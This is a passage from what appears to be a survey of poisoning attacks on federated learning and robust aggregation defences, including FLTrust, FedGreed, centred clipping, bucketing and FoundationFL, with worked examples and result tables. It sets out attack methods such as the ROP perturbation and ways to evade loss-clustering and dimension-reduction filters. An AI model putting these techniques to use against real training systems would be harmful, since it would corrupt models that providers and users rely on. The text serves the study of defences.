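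Some later attacks got past FLTrust. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) optimises malicious models under the constraint that FLTrust does not discard them. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) modifies existing attacks so that their updates keep a positive cosine similarity with the reference throughout training. The modified updates are often as close to the reference as honest ones, or closer, so FLTrust can give them more weight. PoisonedFL also defeated FLTrust on CIFAR-10, but XFED did little damage against it.

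### Loss-based designs from 2025

An update with a low cosine isn't necessarily harmful, so some newer defences directly measure the loss of each client's model on the server's data. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) ranks the clients' models from lowest to highest loss. The server starts with the best model and averages in the next one for as long as this lowers the loss. Suppose a model has one parameter x, the server's loss is (x − 1)²/2, and three clients send 0.7, 1.4 and −0.5. Averaging the first two gives 1.05 and lowers the loss. Adding the third would give 0.53 and raise the loss, so the server stops at 1.05.

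FedGreed's combined model always performs at least as well on the server's data as the best single honest model. FedGreed therefore needs only one honest client per round, and the server doesn't have to know how many clients are malicious. If the server's data are representative, an attacker who wants to raise the model's overall loss can slow training but can do little to reverse it.

The experiments used ten clients, of which three, five or eight were malicious from round 10 of 50. The attackers flipped labels or added random noise. They acted independently and did not adapt their updates to FedGreed. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with five malicious clients.

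| Client data | Attack | FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly skewed | Flipped labels | 61.6 | 22.7 | 33.6 |
| Mildly skewed | Noise | 61.6 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Highly skewed | Flipped labels | 37.6 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Highly skewed | Noise | 10.1 | 16.2 | 10.1 |

With highly skewed data and noise, FedGreed did no better than guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, with three malicious clients and similarly skewed data, it reached 19.4% accuracy, while Multi-Krum reached 79.8% without trusted data. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client that has seen only a few classes may barely improve the model on the server's data, so its loss can resemble an attacker's. FedGreed is still guaranteed to do as well as the best single client, but that guarantee is of little use when clients have seen only a few classes.

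*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. The server splits the clients' losses into a low group and a high group with 2-means clustering, which assigns each value to the nearer of two centres, and averages the models of the clients in the low group. With five of ten clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 65% under flipped labels, reversed updates and noise, compared with 67% without an attack. Multi-Krum did equally well on CIFAR-10 but fell to about half its normal accuracy under flipped labels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Its guarantee also does not cover as many as five malicious clients out of ten.

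These tests used only IID data and again left out coordinated attacks, including *A Little Is Enough* and the scaled reversal by Xie and colleagues. An attacker who knew the rule could easily evade it. Suppose the honest models have losses near 0.5, four malicious models have losses of 3, and the attacker also submits a useless fifth model with a loss of 1,000. The clustering would put the fifth model in its own group and the other four in the low-loss group with the honest models.

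*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores each update by multiplying FLTrust's clipped cosine by a penalty for unfairness. The penalty grows with the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the model correctly gives a positive prediction. The server averages the updates that score above a threshold. The server's data consist of real examples equal to 1% of the training set and synthetic examples equal to another 4%.

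On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, GuardFed reached 65.8% accuracy under Xie and colleagues' attack with IID data, compared with 65.7% for the median and 64.2% for FLTrust. Its clear advantage was fairness, where the gap between groups was 0.047, compared with 0.190 for FLTrust. The other attacks tested flipped the recorded race or gender in the training data, or combined this with Xie and colleagues' attack. Li and colleagues did not test an attack designed against GuardFed. GuardFed also omits FLTrust's rescaling, so an attacker could send an update of any length if it stayed above the threshold. When Cao and colleagues removed rescaling from FLTrust, a backdoor attack with greatly enlarged updates raised FLTrust's error to 0.94.

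### The dispute over root datasets

All these defences require collecting data, which federated learning is supposed to make unnecessary. *FL-OA* (2026) argues that requiring a clean root dataset limits their use in practice. It also discusses having a third-party auditor hold the data, but points out that this data would still differ from what is on people's devices.

Defenders reply that the server needs little trusted data. Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label 100 examples, and note that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) points out that an institution may already own suitable examples or can collect a few with explicit consent, so the trusted "root" dataset isn't a pool of clients' private data. In *Federated Art Chase*, the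 provider had already trained the model on clean data, so it could keep 1,000 of those images.

A server with clean data can still need clients, because a dataset large enough to judge updates may be far too small to train a good model. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* compared training an image classifier with and without clients. Training only on the server's trusted images gave at most 28.7% accuracy with 100 images and at most 60.9% with 1,500. Federated training with trusted sets of those sizes exceeded 83% accuracy, even though 60% of clients flipped their labels.

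The size of the root dataset seems to matter less than whether it is representative. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of bias by increasing the share of FLTrust's 100 root examples drawn from a single class. These datasets have ten classes, so a share of 0.1 is unbiased. The table gives error rates.

| Dataset | Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, non-IID | None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
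| | Adaptive | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| | Adaptive | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Adaptive | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

FLTrust tolerates moderate bias. A share of 0.4, four times the correct one, does little harm except on CIFAR-10. At 0.6, the Fashion-MNIST model has an error of only 0.15 without an attack, but the adaptive attack makes it useless. A provider that checked only accuracy without an attack would miss the problem. The attack on the trimmed mean raised the error to just 0.21 in the same case, so when the reference is poor, the adaptive attack can do much more damage than the attack its search starts from. Mouri and colleagues also found that bias in the root dataset lowered FLTrust's accuracy and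 made it more vulnerable on Purchase.

These tests vary only the mix of classes, while the examples still come from the same source as the clients' data. Employees' vocabulary and typing style may also differ from the public's, and one hospital's scans may differ from another's because of the equipment. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the server has only synthetic characters or images from a different dataset, some with missing or partly wrong classes.

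A single reference may also be unsuitable when clients' data differ greatly. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) group clients with similar data under intermediate servers and compute trust scores within each group. They report improvements of more than 50% over FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under Fang and colleagues' attacks. But each group needs a reference that suits its data, so it is harder to argue that 100 examples are enough.

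The root dataset also has to be clean. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider tampers with the dataset or if the provider gathers it from the internet, where an attacker could plant examples.

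## Defences without trusted data: momentum, clipping and mixing

A server without a root dataset cannot check which way the model should move. It can still weaken attacks that hide in the variation among honest updates by reducing that variation, either by averaging each client's updates over time (momentum) or by averaging several clients' updates before applying a robust rule (mixing). It can also limit how far any one client moves the result (clipping).

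### Why a server needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a server cannot reliably reach the best model if it looks only at the current round's updates. Their theorem covers every method whose output stays the same when someone shuffles the clients' names in each round, including Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. For some strongly convex problems, the final loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least the order of

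δσ²/μ,

where δ is the malicious share, σ² the variance of an honest gradient and μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves. More rounds of training do not reduce this error.

An example with two federations of 100 clients shows why tracking each client over time can help a server detect poisoning. In the first, all clients are honest, and each client's gradient is 10 in a random tenth of rounds and 0 in the rest, so the true gradient is 1. In the second, 90 honest clients always send 0 and ten malicious ones always send 10, so the true gradient is 0. In both cases the server receives about ten 10s and ninety 0s per round, so it cannot tell the federations apart unless it tracks which client sent which value. If it does, it can see that the same ten clients send 10 every round in the second federation.

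Client momentum puts this history into the updates themselves. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, client i sends

mᵢ = (1 − β)gᵢ + β × (its previous mᵢ),

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round, its length falls by a factor of about 4.4 with β = 0.9 and 14 with β = 0.99, while the underlying gradient stays much the same if the model changes slowly. A noise-to-signal ratio of 5 then becomes about 1.15 with β = 0.9. By the earlier estimate for Min-Max with 20% of clients malicious, that is too low to reverse the step under any rule except Krum.

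The method works only if the same clients are malicious throughout training. If an attacker can keep changing identities, the theorem applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server register participants in advance. Clients also need to take part often, because otherwise the older gradients in the average were computed on a very different model.

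### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from v, its combined update from the previous round, and computes

v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖),

where τ is a radius that the server chooses. An update within τ of v counts in full. The server pulls any other update straight towards v until it is at distance τ. No client can therefore shift the result by more than τ/n.

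In the nine-client example, suppose the previous combined update was 0.3 and τ is 0.5. The three clients that send −100 then have the same effect as if they had sent −0.2, and the output is 0.12, which has the correct sign, unlike the median of the same updates, −0.2. But if the previous combined update had been 0, centred clipping would give −0.08, so the result depends on a good starting point. The server can repeat the clipping step from the new centre, although the default is a single step. The computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Krum's grows with the square of that number.

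Clipping also keeps unusual honest clients in the average, while Krum and the median tend to ignore them. In one test without attackers, Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before, with 16 clients and one example per batch. The median reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common classes. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, did no better. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean were not limited to 75%.

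In the experiments with attackers, 25 clients trained a network on CIFAR-10. Five clients were malicious in most tests, and 11 were malicious in the test of Xie and colleagues' scaled reversal. Under both the scaled reversal and *A Little Is Enough*, centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack. Momentum generally helped the other rules too.

### An attack on the clipping centre

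*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) argues that these results gave a false sense of security. The older attacks add a push to the current honest mean, but the server clips around its previous combined update. Part of what remains of a clipped malicious update is therefore the honest progress from the previous combined update to the current mean. An attacker who starts from the previous combined update can use the whole clipping radius for the push. An attacker who knows the learning rate can recover that update from the last two global models, as in PoisonedFL.

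Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), works as follows:

1. The attacker forms a target that is nine tenths the previous combined update and one tenth the current honest mean.
2. It takes a vector whose entries are all 1, removes the part that lies along the target, and scales the rest to length 1.
3. It adds the result to the previous combined update and sends the sum from every malicious client.

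Suppose the target and the previous combined update are both (3, 1). The part of (1, 1) at right angles to them is (−0.2, 0.6), which becomes about (−0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length 1. The malicious clients add this vector to the target and send (2.68, 1.95). With τ = 1, the server does not clip the added vector. With τ = 0.1, the server shortens it to a tenth of its length but does not change its direction.

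ROP therefore pushes the model sideways instead of backwards, and does its damage by repeating the push. Momentum leaves an attacker less room to hide, but it also makes the combined update change slowly. Because ROP's starting vector never changes, its successive pushes then point almost the same way. Özfatura and colleagues also measured this effect in the *A Little Is Enough* attack, where the pushes in consecutive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with β = 0.99. When they reversed the push in every other round, training under the trimmed mean proceeded normally.

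Checking the angle between each update and the previous combined update would not expose ROP. With β = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, ROP's updates had an average cosine of 0.77 with the previous combined update, while the honest mean had a cosine of 0.2.

The main tests used 25 clients, five of them malicious. With IID data and β = 0.99, ROP lowered accuracy under centred clipping by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On the easier Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by only 5% to 7%. Özfatura and colleagues also found that with a clipping radius of τ = 0.1, β = 0.99 and non-IID data, the model failed to train under centred clipping even without attackers. This conflicts with the original claim that the radius hardly matters, though the experiment behind that claim used no momentum.

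As a remedy, Özfatura and colleagues make the clipping centre hard to predict. The server sorts clients by the cosine between their updates and the current centre, splits them into clusters, and forms small groups by drawing one client at random from each cluster. It averages each group's updates, clips that average, and uses the result as the centre for the next group. With β = 0.9, this method came close to normal accuracy on CIFAR-10. The tests covered ROP and four older attacks, none of which accounts for the moving centre. The researchers acknowledge that malicious clients who stay near the honest mean may fall into different clusters and end up together in a group.

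### Mixing clients before aggregation

Momentum, like longer local training, reduces batch noise but not the differences between clients' data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows how the mimic attack exploits those differences by having all the malicious clients copy one honest client. No filter can distinguish them from the client they copy, and a rule that selects a typical update may favour that client's data.

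Bucketing reduces the differences between honest updates. The server shuffles all the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. This divides the variance of honest updates by s, but the share of groups containing a malicious client can be as much as s times the share of malicious clients. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, an average of 36% of pairs contain a malicious client. For groups of three, the figure is about 49%, so honest groups have almost no majority when the server takes the median.

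The table shows percentage test accuracy on non-IID MNIST, with and without bucketing in pairs. The first test had no attackers, but some classes were much rarer than others. In the second, five of 25 clients carried out the mimic attack.

| Rule | Rare classes, alone | Rare classes, bucketing | Mimic, alone | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
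| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Bucketing helped Krum and the two medians most. Centred clipping performed well with little help from bucketing, so Karimireddy and colleagues recommend that rule for practical use. In the mimic test, a plain average did at least as well as every robust rule, because five copies of one client's update barely change the average.

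Random grouping can give a bad result by chance, so *Fixing by Mixing* uses deterministic nearest-neighbour mixing instead. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the nine-client example with three updates of −100, the six nearest neighbours of each honest update are the six honest updates, so all six become 0.3. The malicious updates become about −50. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all return 0.3, the exact mean of the honest updates.

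Mixing works less well when the malicious values are close to the honest ones. If the three malicious clients send −0.6, as they do under Min-Max, mixing improves Krum's output from −0.6 to −0.42 but worsens the median's from −0.2 to −0.42. The malicious values are now among the nearest neighbours of the lower honest values, so mixing pulls those honest values down. The malicious share in this example is large, at a third of the clients, but the example shows that mixing does not help every rule in every round.

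The experiments in *Fixing by Mixing* gave more favourable results. They used momentum and strongly skewed MNIST data, with four malicious clients out of 17. The attacks were sign flipping, label flipping, the mimic attack, and optimised versions of *A Little Is Enough* and Xie and colleagues' scaled reversal. The table gives percentage accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage. Without an attack, accuracy was 98.0%.

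| Rule | Alone | Bucketing | Nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Under the scaled reversal, the median reached 19.5% accuracy alone, 42.8% with bucketing and 75.2% with mixing. Every rule had its highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, but even the best combination lost 19 points. These figures overstate the performance of all the methods, because they record the highest accuracy at any step of training.

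### What the theory guarantees

Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule a robust aggregator if its output x̂ satisfies

E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²,

where x̄ is the honest mean, ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and c is a constant. The error must therefore disappear if no client is malicious or if all the honest clients agree. Krum and the median do not meet this standard alone, since they can miss the mean without any attacker, but they do with enough bucketing.

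The robustness proof for centred clipping covers malicious shares of up to 10%, with a constant of c = 4,000. At a 10% share, the bound allows an error of 20ρ, which is 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. Most of their experiments use a 20% malicious share, which the proof does not cover.

*Fixing by Mixing* works with the robustness coefficient κ, which compares a rule's squared error with the variance of the honest updates. Mixing changes a coefficient of κ to at most

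8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1).

This bound has the best possible order when few clients are malicious. If κ is 8 and 5 of 100 clients are malicious, the bound falls to 3.8. With 20 malicious clients it rises to 18, so the theorem does not explain why mixing helped so much in the experiments, where 24% of clients were malicious.

A bound on κ leads to a guarantee about the whole of training. Let f be the average loss of the honest clients, which is a function of the model here and not a number of clients. Let G² limit the average squared distance between the honest clients' full gradients and their mean. If clients send full gradients, then after T steps the server can pick a model whose gradient satisfies

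‖∇f‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(f₀ − f*)/T,

where L limits how fast the gradient changes, f₀ is the starting loss and f* the lowest possible loss. The last term vanishes with longer training. With small batches and client momentum, a similar bound holds on average, and the extra term for batch noise also vanishes. The error from differences in clients' data remains.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any algorithm, there are clients for which the squared gradient at the end is at least of the order δG². Suppose ten hospitals train a model with one parameter. The best value is 0 for nine of them and 10 for the tenth, and each hospital's loss is half the squared distance from its best value. The best shared value is 1 if the tenth hospital is honest, but 0 if it is malicious and only pretends to have such data. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so whatever value it chooses will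 be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. Remembering past rounds doesn't help, because the two cases produce the same updates in every round.

These theorems partly answer Xie and colleagues' criticism that a bounded distance does not secure the direction of training. They still assume a bounded distance, but they derive its effect on the outcome of training. An attacker may reverse individual steps, but the server can eventually find a model whose gradient has a length of at most about 2√κ × G. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, this limit is 1.15G for the lowest possible κ and 5.7G for a κ of 8. The 1.15G limit is a useful guarantee if clients have similar data. If their data differ greatly, training with even the best rule may stop at a model that honest clients could still improve a lot.

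The guarantee is even weaker for deep networks. A small gradient shows only that the loss is nearly flat, which can happen at a poor model, so the bound does not ensure good accuracy. The theorems also assume that the same limit G holds for every possible model, and that clients send a gradient or momentum after each step instead of training locally for several steps.

Large networks may escape the lower bound if one model can fit every honest client's data, because the differences between honest gradients then shrink along with the mean gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence in this case if the average squared difference between honest gradients and their mean is at most B²‖∇f‖², with B² below 1/(60cδ). They consider such agreement typical of realistic settings, but the threshold is strict. Even with c = 1 and 20% of clients malicious, honest gradients must typically differ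 from their mean by less than about 29% of its length.

### Filtering by signs, clusters and learned weights

SignGuard, introduced in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, filters updates before the server applies a rule such as the trimmed mean. The server compares simple statistics of the signs in each update, such as the share of positive entries, and removes updates that look unusual. These statistics can reveal attacks that distance comparisons miss. In the paper, even the simplest of them exposed most of the attacks.

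This test easily detects *A Little Is Enough*, because the attack shifts every parameter in the same direction. Suppose σ is the spread among clients in each parameter, and the honest means are normally distributed across parameters around 0 with a standard deviation of σ/2. About half the entries in an honest update are then positive. If the attacker subtracts σ from every mean, only about 2% of the entries in its update are positive.

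A direct reversal is harder to detect. It swaps the positive and negative entries, so if honest updates contain equal numbers of each, the shares do not change. Sign counts also do not measure magnitude, so an attacker can scale up an update without changing them. These gaps may help explain why XFED did so much damage under SignGuard on MNIST.

*EnCAgg* (2026) reduces updates to a few dimensions, clusters the results to filter the updates, and aggregates the original versions of those that pass. Its experiments include an attack designed against it, based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method of tailoring attacks to a known rule. The attacker simulates the reduction, clustering and filtering, and adjusts its updates until they are likely to pass. The full updates still push the model, but their reduced versions look similar to honest ones. If the reduction were a linear projection of 199,210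 parameters onto two dimensions, the attacker could push in 199,208 independent directions without changing the reduced update.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* has the server learn the clients' weights together with the model instead of using a fixed filter. The server alternates between finding the best weights for the current model and improving the model with those weights. The paper proves that under attack the weights and the model converge to a neighbourhood of the optimum rather than the optimum itself, which fits the lower bound for non-IID data. The experiments cover five types of attack on two datasets.

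### Adding updates made by the server

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that the median and the trimmed mean are good enough if the server first makes the updates more alike. Their method, FoundationFL, has three steps:

1. For each parameter, the server finds the largest and smallest values that any client sent. These form two extreme vectors.
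2. It measures each update's distance to the nearer of the two extremes and picks the update for which this distance is greatest.
3. It adds copies of that update, by default half as many as there are clients, and applies the median or the trimmed mean to the enlarged set.

Suppose the malicious clients in the nine-client example send −0.7, −0.8 and −0.9. The extremes are −0.9 and 1.3, and the update furthest from both is 0.1. Adding four extra copies of 0.1 moves the median from −0.2 to 0.1, which restores the correct sign. The trimmed mean improves from −0.23 to −0.04.

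The table gives test error rates under the trimmed mean, without and with FoundationFL, when a fifth of the clients were malicious. The attack from outside the honest range is the one that Fang, Cao and colleagues designed for the trimmed mean in 2019.

| Dataset | No attack | Outside the honest range | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 → 0.05 | 0.27 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
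| HAR | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.26 → 0.08 | 0.16 → 0.09 |
| Purchase | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.47 → 0.21 | 0.40 → 0.21 |

FoundationFL nearly eliminated the damage in every case, without trusted data. The seven attacks in the main comparison all predate it, so they don't test what an attacker could do by targeting the server's choice of which update to copy. The paper assumes that the attacker can't see the updates the server adds, but also that the attacker knows the rule and every client's update, which is enough to work out which update the server will copy.

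The selection step looks vulnerable to such an attacker. Suppose a model has two parameters and the clients' values for each range from −1 to 1, so the extremes are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). An honest update of (0, 0) is at distance 1.41 from both extremes, while a malicious update of (1, −1) is at distance 2. The server would copy the malicious update because it is farther away. An update that opposes honest training often mixes positive and negative values like this, because honest training raises some parameters and lowers others.

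The results in the table suggest that this did not happen in the experiments. The paper's description is also inconsistent: it treats a high score as a sign of malice in one sentence but selects the highest score in the next. The code that Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues ran would show which choice produced the results. Their convergence proof does not settle the matter, because it assumes strongly convex losses and server updates made from clean data, which FoundationFL does not use.

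## How far the threat reaches in deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker about a fifth of the clients, and many had every client take part in every round. A federation of phones may have millions of clients and use only a few at a time. The danger in practice therefore depends on how many clients an attacker could control and how often the server picks them.

### The case that the threat is overstated

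Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research on these attacks assumes far more malicious clients than a production system would face. Google's Gboard keyboard, for example, has about a billion installations. The best-known attacks may require control of 25% of them, or 250 million phones.

Model poisoning is expensive because the attacker has to break into each phone's software to change its update. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and remove their protections, pay for access to a network of infected devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade antivirus software and Android's integrity checks, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training program. Controlling even 0.01% of Gboard's installations at $25 each would cost $2.5 million, and controlling 25% would cost more than $6 billion.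 Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a team with such access could turn to bank fraud or ransomware instead.

Based on surveys and discussions among experts, the plausible limit is about 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which requires less access. These limits do not come from counts of compromised devices. The table compares this view of real systems with the settings of earlier research.

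| | Phones | Institutions | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands to billions | 2 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Clients used per round | A small fraction | All | All |
| Malicious share, model poisoning | Up to 0.01% | Considered impractical | 20% to 50% |

### Tests with very few malicious clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 5,000 on Purchase and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, with 25 or 50 clients per round. They also designed a stronger model poisoning attack, in which the attacker trains the global model to increase its loss on honest data, then scales the resulting update to move the server's result as far as possible under the aggregation rule. The table gives test accuracy under plain averaging, in percent.

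| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper gives inconsistent accuracy losses for FEMNIST. In one place they are ten points for model poisoning and two for data poisoning, and in another they are about two and five. The CIFAR-10 figure is also hard to interpret, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

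These results don't show that plain averaging is safe. With 0.01% of clients malicious, a FEMNIST round of 50 clients has only a 0.5% chance of including a malicious one, but over 500 rounds the chance of at least one appearing is 92%. A single malicious update can ruin the model, because the attacker can multiply it by 10²⁰. The reported accuracy stays high because the paper uses the best global model from any round, which may come from before the first malicious update. To get that accuracy in practice, a provider would have to notice the collapse and restore the earlier model. With 5,000 clients per round, which the paper gives as the upper end for production systems, about 39% of rounds would include a malicious client.

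The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With the same shares of malicious clients, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points under norm bounding. Limiting how much data each client could contribute also made data poisoning nearly harmless in most tests.

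Norm bounding is attractive to a provider because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of clients, while Multi-Krum's grows with the square of that number. Some robust rules also reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, but Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%.

### Fake clients, malware and verification

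MPAF and PoisonedFL use fake clients, which are cheap to run on emulators and avoid the cost of breaking into phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients by assuming that production systems already block fake accounts. They argue that a provider that let in millions of them should fix its verification before it deploys federated learning. They cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which shows that fake accounts are cheap to create and that a large company can remove them in bulk.

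Mouri and colleagues accept that client verification may catch fake clients and propose malware on real phones instead. XFED's clients work independently, so the attacker doesn't need a control server that defenders could find and shut down. In their example, malware arrives through a malicious app or a compromised software update, detects that the phone takes part in Gboard's training, and changes the model updates before the phone sends them.

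XFED removes the need for compromised clients to coordinate, but an attacker must still infect many phones. Controlling a fifth of the clients would take 200,000 phones in a system with a million clients, and 200 million across Gboard's installations. The smallest share XFED tested was 1% of clients, which is still 100 times the proposed limit for model poisoning. A compromised update to a popular app could reach that many phones at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a company insider who could do this would probably control the server too, and so wouldn't need to get past its aggregation rule.

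Verifying that a phone is genuine and its software unmodified should stop emulators and some malware, but it doesn't show that the training data are real. An owner can still type nonsense on a genuine phone. With unmodified software, though, an attacker can only poison the data, which did little damage in these tests.

The Gboard attack is hypothetical. Mouri and colleagues cite malware as precedent, but it was used for other purposes: Triada took control of Android phones, Joker stole data through malicious apps, and Stuxnet attacked industrial control systems. Neither side presents a documented attack on a deployed federated system. But a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a provider may not notice a small loss of accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that could have reached 85% accuracy but only reaches 78% to 82%. With nothing to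 compare it to, the provider may assume this is the best possible result.

### Federations of a few institutions

In a federation of ten hospitals, an attacker who compromises one controls 10% of the clients, which is 1,000 times the limit proposed for phones. Every hospital usually takes part in every round, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the server to pick the compromised one.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such a break-in is unlikely. Institutions have contracts with one another and use professionally maintained systems, and an institution that attacked its partners would risk criminal liability. An outside attacker would also have to stay in the system throughout training, whereas many data thefts are over quickly. Mouri and colleagues likewise consider coordinated attacks unrealistic in these federations.

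Neither paper tests this argument, which is about how hard it is to get in, not how much damage an attacker could do afterwards. The experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues cover only data poisoning, in which some of the institutions' customers or patients supply false data. They used 50 institutions and either spread the malicious users evenly or concentrated them in a few institutions. Even plain averaging withstood the attack, because honest users outnumbered malicious ones within each institution when the malicious users were spread evenly, and honest institutions outnumbered malicious ones when they were concentrated.

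In a federation of institutions such as hospitals, a member could still be dishonest or have its server hacked, and the laboratory results apply more directly than they do to phones. Robust rules also take little compute with ten clients, which strengthens the case for using one, provided that it doesn't discard an unusual but honest hospital.

### What determines the damage

Fang and colleagues found that their attacks on the median and the trimmed mean became effective only when more than 10% to 15% of clients were malicious. This is because an attacker who controls fewer clients can shift the aggregate less. By the earlier estimate, 20 malicious clients in 100 can shift the trimmed mean by about 0.42 standard deviations of the honest updates, but one can shift it by only about 0.03. A single client can therefore reverse the direction of a parameter's update only if honest clients barely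 agree on that direction.

Sampling clients doesn't change the attacker's average weight, but makes it vary between rounds. Suppose 1% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 50 clients per round. Only about one round in 6,900 will include five or more malicious clients, so the attacker will rarely reach the share at which Fang and colleagues' attacks began to work. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round had no noticeable effect on attacks, except for model poisoning under plain averaging, where one malicious update is enough.

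When fewer rounds are poisoned, honest clients also have time to repair the damage. In the earlier example with loss x²/2, an attacker who shifts the gradient by 0.5 in only one round in ten keeps the model about 0.05 from its best value, compared with 0.5 if the attacker does so every round.

Longer local training also limits the attacker. The FEMNIST clients in the production tests each took about ten steps per round, which by the earlier estimate cuts the ratio of batch noise to signal by a factor of about three. As expected, Zhang and colleagues found that on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, Min-Max lowered accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points across their defences when clients took one step per round, but by only about one point when they took several. There were exceptions, such as *A Little Is Enough* on IID MNIST data, which lowered accuracy by eight points with one step and 45 with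 several.

Differences between clients' data widen the spread of their updates, which gives the attacker more room to deviate. In the same benchmark, with one step per round on MNIST, Min-Max lowered accuracy by about 10 points with IID data and 66 with non-IID data. But a wide spread doesn't help the attacker much when very few clients are malicious, which is why Shejwalkar and colleagues found little damage under robust rules even with strongly non-IID data.

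### Clients that work at different speeds

Waiting for the slowest client can hold up a whole round. In semi-asynchronous training, the server stores updates as they arrive and combines them when it has enough or when a set time has passed. Some updates therefore come from clients that started with an older global model.

Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, point out that honest updates spread further apart when slow clients report gradients computed on an older model. Suppose two clients have identical data and their loss is x²/2. The slow client computes a gradient of 4 when x is 4. By the time it reports, x has fallen to 2, and the fast client computes a gradient of 2. The two honest gradients differ by 2, even with identical data and no noise. In a test with 60 clients and IID data, Pang and colleagues found that updates were visibly more scattered than in ordinary synchronous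 training.

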